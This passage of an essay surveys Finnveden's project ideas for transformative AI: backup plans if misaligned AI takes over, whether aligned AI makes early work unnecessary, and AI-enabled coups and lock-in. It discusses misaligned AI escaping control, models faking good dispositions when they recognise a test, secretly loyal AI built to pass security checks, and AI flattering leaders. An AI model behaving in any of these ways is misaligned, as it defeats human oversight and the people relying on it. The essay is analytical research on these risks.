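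The concrete projects appeared on 3 January 2024, in Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024). *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (Finnveden, 2024) introduced them on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. Each project had to be especially valuable if transformative AI was coming within about ten years, and its main purpose had to be something other than aligning or controlling AI. Most would still be worth doing if aligned AI were guaranteed, while others would be most valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable.

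He also left out projects mainly about engineered pandemics. The series therefore didn't cover Karnofsky's example of home biology tools that could kill millions, though that example is among the clearest cases of an obedient AI system doing enormous harm.

Finnveden also tagged projects by the skills or kinds of work involved, so that readers could easily search for projects they could work on. The eight tags were machine learning, empirical research, philosophical or conceptual work, surveys and interviews, advocacy, governance, writing, and forecasting.

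The series consists of four lists. The first is about governance during explosive growth, and one of Finnveden's favourite ideas was to write norms for how states and AI companies should act if an intelligence explosion seems possible. The second is about epistemics and includes an idea for an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions. The third is about the sentience and rights of digital minds, and Finnveden wanted someone to make existing proposals for AI companies detailed enough to adopt easily. The fourth combines backup plans for misaligned AI with research on cooperation.

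Most entries were informal notes that needed more thought before anybody could start work, so the series only partly turned questions into projects. Finnveden said that few of the ideas were his own. He thanked Karnofsky, Christiano, Shulman and Carlsmith, among others, for comments, so the series was no more independent than the earlier lists. Its main contribution was to break the problems on those lists into smaller tasks.

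### Preferring one misaligned AI to another

Bostrom had treated other questions as hardly mattering after a misaligned takeover. Finnveden thought it still mattered which misaligned systems took over, because some might be much worse than others. If humanity could neither align its systems nor agree to stop building them, it might still influence which kind took power. He had no doubt that settling for this would be far worse than building systems that were aligned and corrigible (they would let people correct them or switch them off).

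One group of desirable traits concerns how an AI treats other powerful agents. Misaligned systems might at some point escape control and plausibly be able to take over, while humans, perhaps helped by aligned AI, still have a reasonable chance of defeating them. A settlement could leave both sides better off than a war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and a co-author analyze this situation in legal terms. They compare it to strategic competition between countries with incompatible goals, which can also end in catastrophic violence.

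An AI's attitude to resources would affect whether it accepted a settlement. Suppose it can take a guaranteed tenth of the world's resources, or fight for all of them with a 20% chance of winning and nothing if it loses. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share, fighting is worth twice as much. If each further unit matters less than the last, so that satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, the guaranteed tenth is worth about 0.32 and the fight 0.2. This invented example shows why Finnveden preferred systems with diminishing returns. If the effect were strong enough, such a system might have little reason to overthrow humans, at least if people had credibly promised to treat digital minds well.

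He also wanted to avoid spite, a desire to frustrate others for its own sake. Human sadism shows that something like it can arise naturally. Another desirable trait was what Bostrom called porous values, which other agents can satisfy with very few resources.

Some of Finnveden's reasons extend to civilisations too far away to contact. A few of these civilisations might share many human values, and he would want an AI from Earth to treat them well. It might also be possible to cooperate with them without communicating. For example, two agents might reason almost identically but live in different galaxies and want different things. Each can give up one unit of something it values to create three units of what the other values. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only the effects of its act, and since nothing it does can reach the other galaxy, it gives nothing. An agent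 that follows evidential decision theory also treats its choice as evidence about the world. If it gives, the other agent probably gives too, so it can expect a net gain of two units.

Philosophers call this kind of cooperation acausal, and Finnveden used the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds" for the version involving many distant agents. It requires that such agents exist, reason alike and have some idea of what the others want. Nobody can check by experiment whether they exist, so that assumption is a weak basis for choosing how to train an AI. Philosophers also disagree about whether evidential decision theory is correct.

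Another group of ideas would go beyond making AI behave better towards others and give humans a reason to want a particular AI in power. Christiano had suggested simulating AI systems that face a decision like humanity's, whether to hand power to an alien mind they have designed. If the simulated AIs hand power to minds that would themselves have cooperated, humans might have reason to hand power to those AIs. The moral reason is a version of the Golden Rule, and the pragmatic one is that humans might themselves be in such a simulation, where cooperation would earn them power. Finnveden called the whole idea incredibly complicated and was not sure there was anything to it.

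He was also fairly sceptical of trying to give misaligned AI a large share of human values. Those values are complex, and any method precise enough to copy much of them could probably also make the AI safe. An almost correct copy could also be dangerous, because an AI that understood what people care about but got one part badly wrong might do more harm than one with no interest in people.

A more modest hope was that an AI might care just enough about humans to leave them a small utopia. The solar system holds a negligible share of the resources an expanding AI could reach, and Finnveden thought the AI could easily stop its inhabitants from becoming rivals. An AI that was almost indifferent to humans might therefore still spare them, as long as it had no wish to harm them and no urgent plans for Earth. It might also be kinder if people had treated AI systems well and it had absorbed some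 sense of justice from its training. He also thought it reasonably likely that AI would spare humans because of trade with distant civilisations, but this depends on acausal cooperation, which is uncertain, as well as on what the AI is like.

### How anyone could influence a system they had failed to align

Finnveden suggested that a developer who cannot align an AI might still be able to give it other good traits, because some traits may be easier to produce than others. Corrigibility, for example, might be very unnatural for a capable mind, while an absence of spite might be common under many kinds of training. He proposed studying how a model's training data, prompts and training methods shape its "personality", then choosing the conditions that tend to produce the wanted traits.

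Ethan Perez and colleagues had already used AI to write many test questions for each tendency they wanted to measure, which reduced the risk of being misled by the wording of one question. They compared models of different sizes, with and without training on human feedback, and checked whether a model changed its answers after users described themselves. Finnveden wanted to extend this work to more kinds of training and more precisely described dilemmas. For example, a researcher could train some systems only on zero-sum games and others on games that also reward cooperation, then see which became spiteful.

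He doubted that directly training a model to behave well in test cases would be enough, though it was a natural place to start. The behaviour has to last into strange situations where humans no longer have control, and nobody can put a model in a real one beforehand. Training might fix only the cases that testers can see. Moreover, the plan matters only if alignment has failed, in which case simple training for good behaviour has probably failed too.

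He thought a trait might extend further if it appeared without such targeted training. Developers could train several models under different conditions, test them all, and release the one with the best dispositions. He called this a "hail-mary effort" because a capable model might recognise the test and pretend to have them.

The case for backup plans therefore depends on developers understanding AI personalities well enough to remove spite but not well enough to keep control. This is conceivable, and the research might also uncover ways of making models corrigible. Finnveden thought that being able to influence many valuable traits would make the research perhaps three times as exciting, not 100 times. That seems about right, because the best result of this work might be a contribution to ordinary alignment.

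### Cooperation, threats and dangerous knowledge

The other half of the fourth list concerns cooperation, including cooperation between AI systems that obey their owners perfectly. Allan Dafoe and colleagues had divided the field into cooperation among AI systems, cooperation between AI and humans, and tools that help humans cooperate with one another. Finnveden covered cooperation briefly because others had already written about it.

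He was especially interested in surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. Suppose a blackmailer demands money from a company and threatens to wreck its factory. The company's AI pays seven times out of ten, and in the other three cases the blackmailer wrecks the factory. Suppose the AI then adopts a genuine aversion to a purple flag flying over the blackmailer's house, and becomes just as willing to pay to prevent the flag as it was to save the factory. The blackmailer can threaten to raise the flag instead and still collect seven times out of ten. In the other three cases, the flag goes up but the factory survives.

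This is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off than under the old way, whatever that was. It does not stop blackmail, since the company pays as often as before. It also works only if the blackmailer believes that the AI will pay to prevent the flag. If a human manager has the final say, they may refuse because they know a flag does no damage, which gives the blackmailer a reason to threaten the factory again. Finnveden therefore wanted research on when surrogate goals are credible, particularly while humans remain involved. He also suggested building them into current language models and testing whether the models would keep them when modifying themselves or designing successors.

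AI might also help people negotiate. It could search through more proposals, involving more parties, than human diplomats have time to consider, and people could still read and approve the result. Negotiators often hide their willingness to compromise because revealing it weakens their position. Finnveden speculated that an AI could make an unattractive proposal more safely, since its owner could later dismiss it as an error. But the other side may learn to ignore offers that are so easy to disown. He said he did not know what the main obstacles to AI negotiation were, or how much AI could do about them.

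His strangest worry was that an intelligence explosion might rapidly expand humanity's knowledge of distant civilisations, and that some of this knowledge could spoil opportunities to cooperate with them. He thought people should first work out what was safe to learn. Existing theories of rational choice provide only part of the answer.

### Wiser and less demanding AI

In early 2024 a researcher on the Astra fellowship, which supports work on AI safety, explained this danger more simply in another list on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alice and Bob each might lose all their money, so both benefit from agreeing in advance that whoever keeps theirs will share it. But if Alice can find out beforehand whether she will lose hers, she will accept the deal only when she knows she needs it. Once Bob realises this, he refuses. In ordinary life Alice might hide what she had learned, but the researcher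 thought this would be very difficult in acausal cooperation. An AI-assisted civilisation could therefore lose a valuable agreement by learning too much before making it.

The list overlapped heavily with Finnveden's but gave more attention to making AI wise. It covered issues that might matter about as much as keeping AI under human control, and the researcher presented it as a quick summary of years of conversations. The researcher used "wisdom" to mean careful moral and philosophical reflection more than skill at forecasting. Ideally, developers would prepare AI to reason well about difficult philosophical questions in general. If that proved too hard, they could improve its reasoning on a few especially important questions or, as a last resort, train it to hold particular views. Training it to hold particular views would be easiest, but it would also lock the developers' own mistakes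 into the AI, which Bostrom had hoped to avoid by deferring to superintelligence.

The researcher also tried to define "fussiness", roughly how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy. An AI that cares only about its immediate surroundings does not mind what others do elsewhere, which may make it seem less fussy, but distant agents also have nothing to offer it in trade. An AI with wider concerns has more to gain from trade but also more reasons for conflict. "Less fussy" is therefore too vague to be a training target until someone decides whether lost trade or conflict matters more.

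Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when it helps nobody, and an AI that learns from human writing might become spiteful by taking this idea to an extreme. In an example the researcher admitted to cherry-picking, GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for Hitler if people could revive him and keep him alive forever. One selected answer is weak evidence of how an AI would act with real power, but the researcher proposed a more informative experiment, which would show a model examples of punishments that most people consider just and then test whether it began to favour unreasonable ones.

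The researcher gave more space than Finnveden to the danger of an AI that is almost aligned. The simplest case is a "sign flip", where a system does the reverse of what its developers want. OpenAI accidentally produced one while training GPT-2, an early language model. A flip that complete should be obvious long before a system is released, and the researcher was unsure whether large-scale harm of this kind was realistic. Smaller mistakes might be easier to miss. For example, the head of an important company might give a very capable AI five pages of instructions, patched together over time, in which somebody has written "fewest" instead of "most". The AI's activities might look like ordinary business for a while. The researcher suggested an easy remedy, which was that AI companies could have a language model check customers' standing instructions for such errors before a system acted on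 them.

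## Would aligned AI solve the remaining problems for us?

People would need many years to work through the problems on Finnveden's lists. If aligned AI will soon do the same work better and for almost nothing, most of that effort may achieve very little. Finnveden called this delegation argument "pretty good", and anyone who wants money or people for the wider agenda has to answer it.

### The case for waiting

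Bostrom had argued that a misaligned superintelligence would make even the best plan for digital minds or for sharing power useless. An aligned one could give people a better plan than any they could have written themselves. Either way, human work on anything except alignment seems to achieve little.

The argument becomes more persuasive if AI rapidly increases the total amount of cognitive labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, rejects the view that alignment decides everything, but some of its figures support waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in human research effort at less than 5% a year and estimate that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. If that continues after the AI total catches up with the human one, a few more years of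 AI work would far exceed everything people had done before. They accept the argument for the search for new medicines. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for promising molecules by hand today can make a difference only in the few years before it does.

Later researchers will also know more. Someone who drafts laws today for living alongside superintelligent agents has to guess what those agents will be like and whether such laws will matter at all. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Rose Hadshar and her co-authors, includes this point in its case for punting some questions, or leaving them for later. Its starting point is that AI strategy has more open questions than people to work on them. Researchers who work on questions that AI will soon answer have less time to help with decisions that somebody has to make next year.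 This version of the argument is hard to dismiss because someone can accept it and still think that the postponed questions matter more in the end.

The argument does not apply to backup plans for misaligned AI. If alignment fails, there will be no trustworthy AI to ask for advice, so people have to make those plans beforehand. Finnveden gave this as one of his replies. It is correct, but it applies only to a part of his agenda whose prospects were already doubtful, and the other items on his lists need a different defence.

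### Which abilities come first

Finnveden's first reply was that a problem could appear before AI is good enough to deal with it. For example, AI might become extremely persuasive before it is any good at working out how a society should protect itself from persuasion. Nobody knows how much AI will speed up each field, so for every problem on the list there is some chance that AI will speed up the developments that cause it before it speeds up the work on solving it.

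MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the same could happen with attempts to seize power. Someone might use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A far more capable system developed later could not help the losers, because the winner would own it and, if it were aligned, it would do what the winner wanted.

This reply depends on AI's abilities arriving unevenly, and by 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence that they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged". Leading systems perform at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, yet AI still does many tasks badly. AI has progressed especially fast in mathematics. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), it has solved many of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test that experts designed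 to be as difficult as possible. AI agents have also written hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents tried to produce machine-learning papers good enough for a top conference, with almost unlimited computing power. The agents managed the hardware and ran demanding experiments without human help, and experts found their initial hypotheses cogent and interesting. But when the experiments refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach. They also lacked judgement about which criticisms to act on and which parts of the question would make an interesting paper. Two case studies can't establish much about research in general, but these fit Finnveden's fear that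 AI's engineering ability would get ahead of its judgement.

James Tillman suggests a possible reason in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026). He considers an AI system that uses far more computing power on a task than it used on almost any single task in training. He expects the extra computing power to keep improving results for longest where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics or hacking. Someone designing a constitution for a world with digital people gets no such signal, and may not learn for decades whether the design was good.

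There is also a reason to expect good strategic advice fairly soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that AI will speed up a field most when progress needs only reasoning or simulation, and least when it needs slow experiments. A commenter on the post by Hadshar et al. observed that strategy about the future is about as purely intellectual as work gets. But AI may also do better where answers are easy to check, and we can't tell from mathematics which factor matters more, because mathematics needs only reasoning and is also easy to check. The case studies of AI research are slightly more informative. Deciding what to try after a failed experiment is also a matter of thought, and the agents were bad at it. That suggests ease of checking matters a good deal, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to ask AI about ethics or government, where answers are hard to check. None of these sources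 tested such advice directly.

The gaps in AI's abilities may not last. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that people keep an advantage in long projects that demand high reliability and in genuinely new problems, though this advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether the unevenness is a basic property of AI or appears only because people compare AI with themselves. Tillman also expects extra computing to help in more fields as AI systems learn to detect finer differences in quality.

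The evidence supports Finnveden's premise that abilities arrive unevenly, but it does not show that the harmful ones will come first in any particular case. The gap before protective abilities arrive would also have to last long enough for somebody to do permanent damage. Finnveden suggested trying to speed up AI's ability to solve problems relative to its ability to cause them. This proposal keeps much of the delegation argument, since early human work would help make delegation possible sooner.

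### Good advice can come too late

Finnveden's second reply grants that the AI is an excellent adviser. Even so, he thought that a month might be too short for governments to settle on a system of global governance. Delegation works only if

date of good advice + time institutions need to act ≤ date the problem becomes irreversible.

The quality of the advice affects this condition only by determining the starting time. The numbers below are illustrative and given in months from today, for a case where the advice is perfect and everyone wants to follow it.

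| Case | Good advice arrives | Institutions need | Solution in place | Problem irreversible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | 36 | 12 | 48 | 60 | 12 months to spare |
| International treaty | 36 | 30 | 66 | 60 | 6 months late |
| Treaty with 10 months of groundwork done beforehand | 36 | 20 | 56 | 60 | 4 months to spare |
| National regulation, AI progress three times as fast | 12 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 4 months late |

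Drafting the regulation today is probably a waste of time, because it can wait for AI. Work on the treaty has to start earlier, even though the AI will be able to specify exactly what the terms should be. Ten months of early groundwork are enough to save the treaty. This could consist of setting up a forum where the governments meet, agreeing who may inspect what, and training the officials who will have to understand the AI's advice. The terms themselves can be left to the AI, which will write them better.

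The last row shows why faster progress makes delegation harder. Tripling the speed of AI progress brings the advice forward by two years but the deadline by more than three. The gap between them shrinks from 24 months to eight, which is less than the twelve the legislature still needs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the same time pressure by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Speeding up technology without speeding up people is like slowing people down, so they also imagine the century running at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

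Uncertainty about dates makes matters worse. Suppose that good advice is equally likely to arrive in month 24, 36, 48 or 60, that institutions need 12 months to act on it, and that the problem becomes irreversible in month 54. The average arrival date is month 42, so a planner who relies on averages will expect the solution exactly on time, but it will come too late in two of the four cases. A planner who wants to avoid permanent harm should want a large margin.

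AI could also shorten the institutional delay by drafting texts and searching for terms that suit everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could share their governments' secrets with one another, reach a deal, and then forget everything except the deal. This might cut months from a negotiation. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up every slow process. Political terms last for years, replacing a chief executive can take months or years, and people need time to learn enough to judge what an AI adviser tells them.

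Rules can also delay action even when the answer is already known. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly in part because the law requires 15 days' public notice. A month matters little when institutions have years, but it could take up an eighth of the gap in the fast case above. Some preparations also consist of building things. The commenter who thought strategy could wait gave disease monitoring as an example of work that could not wait.

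The condition also implies that early work should aim to make the advice available sooner, for example by collecting the data and framing the questions that would make AI useful on a particular problem. It could also aim to reduce the institutional delay that AI can't, or to postpone the irreversible step. Writing a detailed answer in advance helps only if nobody will have time to write a better one later.

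### Acting before anyone has won

Finnveden also replied that people who start early get more attention. The organisation he proposed for investigating important questions with AI might become a trusted source if it was careful, even-handed and the first of its kind, and its investigations would improve as the models did. Someone who writes early about a problem might likewise shape how others discuss it.

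People who work on a subject early could plausibly gain credibility that AI couldn't supply later, because trust takes years to build and AI can't produce a track record from the past. But careless people also gain credibility by starting early, and their mistakes may then be hard to correct. The argument therefore supports a small amount of good early work on each subject more than a large amount. It is most convincing for subjects that the public will soon hear about anyway, perhaps for misleading reasons, where a few well-informed people could improve the debate from the start.

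Finnveden's point about expectations depends less on forecasts of AI capabilities, because people act now on what they believe is coming. Someone who expects a broadly acceptable outcome may join a coalition to secure at least that much, while someone with no idea what to expect may try to gain power to keep some control over events. If fear leads people to start a race now, AI advice that arrives several years later can't undo it.

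This gives researchers a reason to look for a reassuring plan, though not necessarily a detailed one. The plan could simply be that everyone will consult the AI together and share what it makes possible. Delegating to the AI would then reassure people, provided they trusted whoever controlled it. Most of the early work would go into earning that trust by settling who may use the system and how others can check its use.

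MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Before the race ends, both can gain by promising that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to sign, and even the wisest adviser can't restore the uncertainty.

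MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such a promise credible, since it has to bind a country that may by then be far stronger than all the others. They hope that AI itself could help. If so, AI would have to be good enough to enforce promises before it is good enough to decide the race. They make a similar point about politics within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but people will resist new limits more strongly once they know they stand to gain. The domestic case seems easier, because a country can already use its courts and laws to impose limits before anyone is strong enough to ignore them.

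### What an aligned adviser might not know

Karnofsky doubted that people should count on asking an aligned AI what to do, and explained why in the appendix to his 2022 agenda, a *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. He imagined that the first transformative AI is an upload, a working copy of a human mind on a computer. It would be aligned, and it could make enough copies of itself to amount to a superintelligence. Even so, he did not think that people could just ask it how digital people should vote or whether the world needs a global government.

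The example shows that good intentions and a lot of thinking do not guarantee a right answer. A million copies of a thoughtful person, working for what felt to them like centuries, would probably still make progress on voting rules. But they would share that person's blind spots, and everyone else would want to know why one mind should decide for the whole world. AI that did not start from a human mind might have fewer blind spots, as Bostrom hoped when he proposed deferring to it, but it would have the same trouble getting people to accept its authority.

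Karnofsky also pointed out that developers might deliberately build narrow AI because it is safer. Such a system could advance science and help people achieve fairly well-defined goals without being able to answer broad questions about how society should be run. New technologies could then arrive quickly, with no AI able to give wise advice about them. People might use the narrow system to help build a broader one safely, but that would take time. In the timing example, good advice would come later while the deadline stayed the same.

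More generally, Wei Dai expected even aligned AI to be much better at creating new philosophical problems than at solving them. Better technology gives people more chances to make a serious, permanent mistake by getting a philosophical question wrong. They might lock in their values too early, concede too much when negotiating with an AI that has alien goals, or unknowingly cause suffering inside AI systems.

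Someone who worked at OpenAI replied to Dai that the answers might be fairly objective and easy for a clever AI to see. If so, people would only need to build honest AI, proceed cautiously and ask it the right questions. But the same person put the chance that these problems could wait at less than 50%. Dai answered that nobody can be confident today that AI will find these problems easy. People have already created moral problems with nuclear weapons and farmed animals, and asking intelligent, honest humans has not settled them, because philosophers disagree.

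Dai admitted that his specific arguments for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy were not very strong. He relied mostly on a presumption that people should worry until they have good reason not to. That presumption deserves more weight when mistakes can't be reversed. A town that follows an AI's mistaken advice about noise at night can change the rule a year later, but a government that follows mistaken advice and permanently gives away most of its power can't take it back. Dai's presumption is reasonable for irreversible decisions, but it supports delaying them at least as much as it supports trying to finish the philosophy first.

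He returned to the subject in 2025 in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of AI risks that he had tried to make easier for others to understand. In the discussion below it, he suggested that philosophy may be a slow, general way of dealing with the problems left over after people have found faster methods for mathematics, science and engineering. If so, training that makes AI better at those subjects might do little for its philosophy. He noted that the best scientists and financiers tend not to be the best philosophers, but allowed that this might not hold for AI, which can learn an extra skill more easily than a person can. He also worried that making AI appear good at philosophy would be much easier than making it so, which would give people false confidence. His first choice was to pause AI development, and his second included improving philosophical ability.

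One commenter proposed a test for deciding which of Dai's problems deserve attention now: try to tell a plausible story in which the problem leads to catastrophe even though the AI is aligned in the ordinary sense and lets people correct it. The longer a problem goes without a convincing story, the more likely it is that the problem can wait. The commenter thought that the most esoteric problems on the list, such as whether humanity might influence universes far larger than its own, failed this test. Some of Dai's problems pass it fairly easily, including the bad negotiation with an alien AI. The test is useful, but it works poorly for problems that hardly anyone has tried to write a story about.

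### Asking and listening

Even if AI gives good advice in time, somebody with power still has to ask for it, understand it and act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for personal loyalty or shared ideology. A leader might similarly prefer an AI that flatters them. Access can also be a problem. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models.

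Narrow alignment does little to help with this, because an obedient adviser answers whatever its user asks. It will give a president good advice on how to serve the country, but also on how to stay in office forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to decide early what character AI advisers should have, including which requests they should refuse. They also want more than a few company heads and officials to have access to the advice, but without giving everyone dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

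One of Dai's readers was more pessimistic, and argued that even if philosophers solved ethics tomorrow and gave AI companies the answer, the companies would use it only if it was profitable. The reader proposed weakening the largest companies and spreading the power of AI more widely. Dai doubted that this would help, since the average person is probably no more interested in the foundations of ethics than the head of an AI company. Another reader added that people would still have to compete with one another if they shared the power of AI.

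Anyone who accepts these worries has a reason to prepare for the handover to AI, for instance by changing the rules on which AI tools civil servants may use or by training officials to question what a system tells them. But the worries don't justify having humans work out the answers themselves, because a leader who ignores a superintelligent adviser will probably ignore a human researcher too.

### How much to leave for later

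MacAskill and Moorhouse turned these considerations into a rule for choosing what to work on. They argued that people should prepare now for problems that will arrive before superintelligence can help, such as highly destructive technologies and damage to public reasoning. They said the same of problems where the chance to act will disappear before then, such as new competitive pressures, digital minds and the governance of space. Concentration of power belongs to both groups. They also recommended working to get useful AI advice sooner and to more people. They were willing to leave nanotechnology and technologies for reshaping human preferences mostly for later, although they wanted a few people to develop expertise in them.

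Hadshar and her co-authors were more willing to postpone questions. They wanted researchers to concentrate on an early period ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for research on AI strategy reaches 100 times its present level. They guessed this would take about five years, and perhaps anywhere from one and a half to 15. They thought questions about what happens later should wait unless someone could show they were urgent. For them, it was not enough to say that a subject was important and that few people worked on it, which had been a large part of Finnveden's case.

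Both pieces treat the concentration of power and the effect of AI on public reasoning as early problems, and Hadshar and her co-authors add questions such as which checks on the powerful will stop working once AI does much of the work of government and business. The pieces differ most clearly on space. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought governments might soon agree on rules that would last for decades, while Hadshar and her co-authors expected the important decisions to come only after the early period, when people would have much better advice. There is a similar disagreement about digital minds. Hadshar and her co-authors would postpone questions such as how exactly a company should respond to what its systems report about themselves, but would still study which early decisions might be hard to reverse. Whether a subject can wait therefore depends largely on whether early rules last, and the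 answer may differ between questions within the same subject.

A commenter on their post worked out how strongly the prospect of AI help should count. Suppose that p is the chance that AI will do at least 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, before anyone needs the answer. Otherwise, nobody adds much. If the value of extra work falls in proportion to the total already done, work today keeps at most about

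(1 − p) + p/100

of the value it would have had if no AI help were coming. With p at 50%, it keeps about half its value, and with p at 90% about a tenth. The best project on one subject is quite often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a discount of a half should not rule a subject out. On the same assumptions, a question with a 50% chance of AI help should get about half as much work in total as an equally important question with none, and a question with a 90% chance should get about a tenth.

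One of the post's authors accepted the mathematics but thought that p could often exceed 90%. The author argued that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone reached the moon. Tools for thinking about strategy are also obvious things to build with AI, so they should be in use before AI has its most radical effects. The commenter replied that there were too many ways for this to fail. The right people might lack access to the tools, the world might need time to get used to an idea before acting on it, or AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

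The disagreement matters because the value of early work falls steeply as p approaches 100%. Raising p from 50% to 90% cuts that value by a factor of nearly five, and raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it by more than five again. In 2026, AI still did much better at tasks with checkable answers, which makes 99% hard to defend for questions of judgement. That figure may be about right for a narrow technical question with a distant deadline.

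The author also objected to simply discounting early work on late problems. Such work matters mainly in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive, so researchers should picture those worlds and ask how much they could change there. It might be even better to make sure the help arrives on time. Another commenter suggested doing some of the postponed work anyway, because people find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do. Researchers who have tried to answer a question themselves will be better at explaining it to an AI system and at noticing when its answer sounds convincing but is wrong.

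## Concentrated power, lock-in and misuse

If alignment succeeds, AI systems will serve whoever gives them orders, so much depends on who those people are and whether anyone can stop them. A few people might gain more power than everyone else combined. Alternatively, so many people could hold dangerous technology that one of them eventually uses it to kill millions.

### What a three-month lead is worth

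Karnofsky had compared a few months' lead in AI to a lead of centuries in technology. His point holds with more cautious numbers. Suppose that AI packs a century of progress into six months and that one country is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its lead is then worth

3 months × (100 years ÷ 6 months) = 50 years of technology.

That is roughly the gap between the propeller fighters of 1941 and the stealth aircraft that flew over Baghdad in 1991. The same three months matter much less if progress is slower.

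| Time AI takes to deliver a century of progress | Value of a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 100 years (no speed-up) | 3 months |
| 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 25 years |
| 6 months | 50 years |

The calculation measures what the leader knows how to build, but a new weapon can't win a war until enough of them have been made. If factories and field tests limit progress to a century's worth in ten years, the lead amounts to only two and a half years of ordinary progress, a gap that great powers have often survived. The rival also reaches any given point just three months after the leader, so the leader has little time to make its advantage permanent, for instance by sabotaging the rival's AI project or forcing it to accept terms. Theft of the trained system could end the lead sooner.

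Cold Takes mainly discusses countries and coalitions taking the lead in AI. But a company's AI could also get ahead of its own government's, and a faction inside a government could get ahead of the rest of that government.

### Coups with fewer people

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the power stations and tax offices running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 willing people, each with an independent 1% chance of giving it away. The chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators do not decide independently, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but replacing people with obedient machines removes many chances for someone to refuse.

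Finnveden gave the subject one line in his 2023 memo, asking whether people could avoid a situation in which developers had trained AI to obey one person or a small group but never trained it on cases where those people try to grab power. Karnofsky had raised a related worry in 2022, about someone gaining control of a robot army. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expanded the idea into a long report for Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier.

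The first is open loyalty to one leader. A president or general replaces human staff with AI systems that answer only to him, so he no longer needs human supporters. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project builds systems that pass every security test but will help him seize power. An army might unknowingly buy such systems for its robots, and if AI designs the next generation of AI, it could pass on the hidden loyalty. The third is exclusive access. A few insiders have the only AI that can outperform people at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and they use it to gain influence until they can take over.

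The three researchers thought such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They wanted AI companies to write rules against using AI to seize power and to enforce them both inside the company and among customers. They also wanted companies to test their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several institutions that can check one another. They recommended that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier could not control them all.

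These safeguards look most useful against the second mechanism, because outsiders can look for secret loyalties in a system and most of the people involved would want to find them. They are weaker against a leader who openly orders AI systems loyal to him, since he may also decide whether the rules apply. Telling AI to obey the law does not fully solve this, because elected leaders who become autocrats often change the law first and then obey it. An AI system that resisted them would have to judge for itself when a legal change had gone too far, and people who fear misalignment worry about giving machines that discretion. A narrower rule, such as refusing to help anyone cancel an election or fire on civilians, might avoid some of the difficulty.

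Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on what usually stops coups. It does not assume superintelligence. The first mechanism needs AI reliable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and a government could bring it about gradually through ordinary purchases.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Most dictatorships end when the dictator dies, loses a war or loses the army. A coup matters much more to longtermists if the winners could stay in power indefinitely. Karnofsky had relied on that possibility in his "most important century" series. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that it had no detailed technical report behind it, only informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy. The blog Overcoming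 Bias had also criticised him on this point.

Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman later argued in detail, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. By AGI they meant AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument does not require superintelligence. They said they were defending the feasibility of such institutions, and discussed only briefly whether anyone would build one.

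The first step is to preserve the goal. Writing does this badly, because a text leaves out most of what its author thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma that a new technology has created. A digital mind could preserve much more. It might be a copy of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent years asking the founders how they would settle difficult cases.

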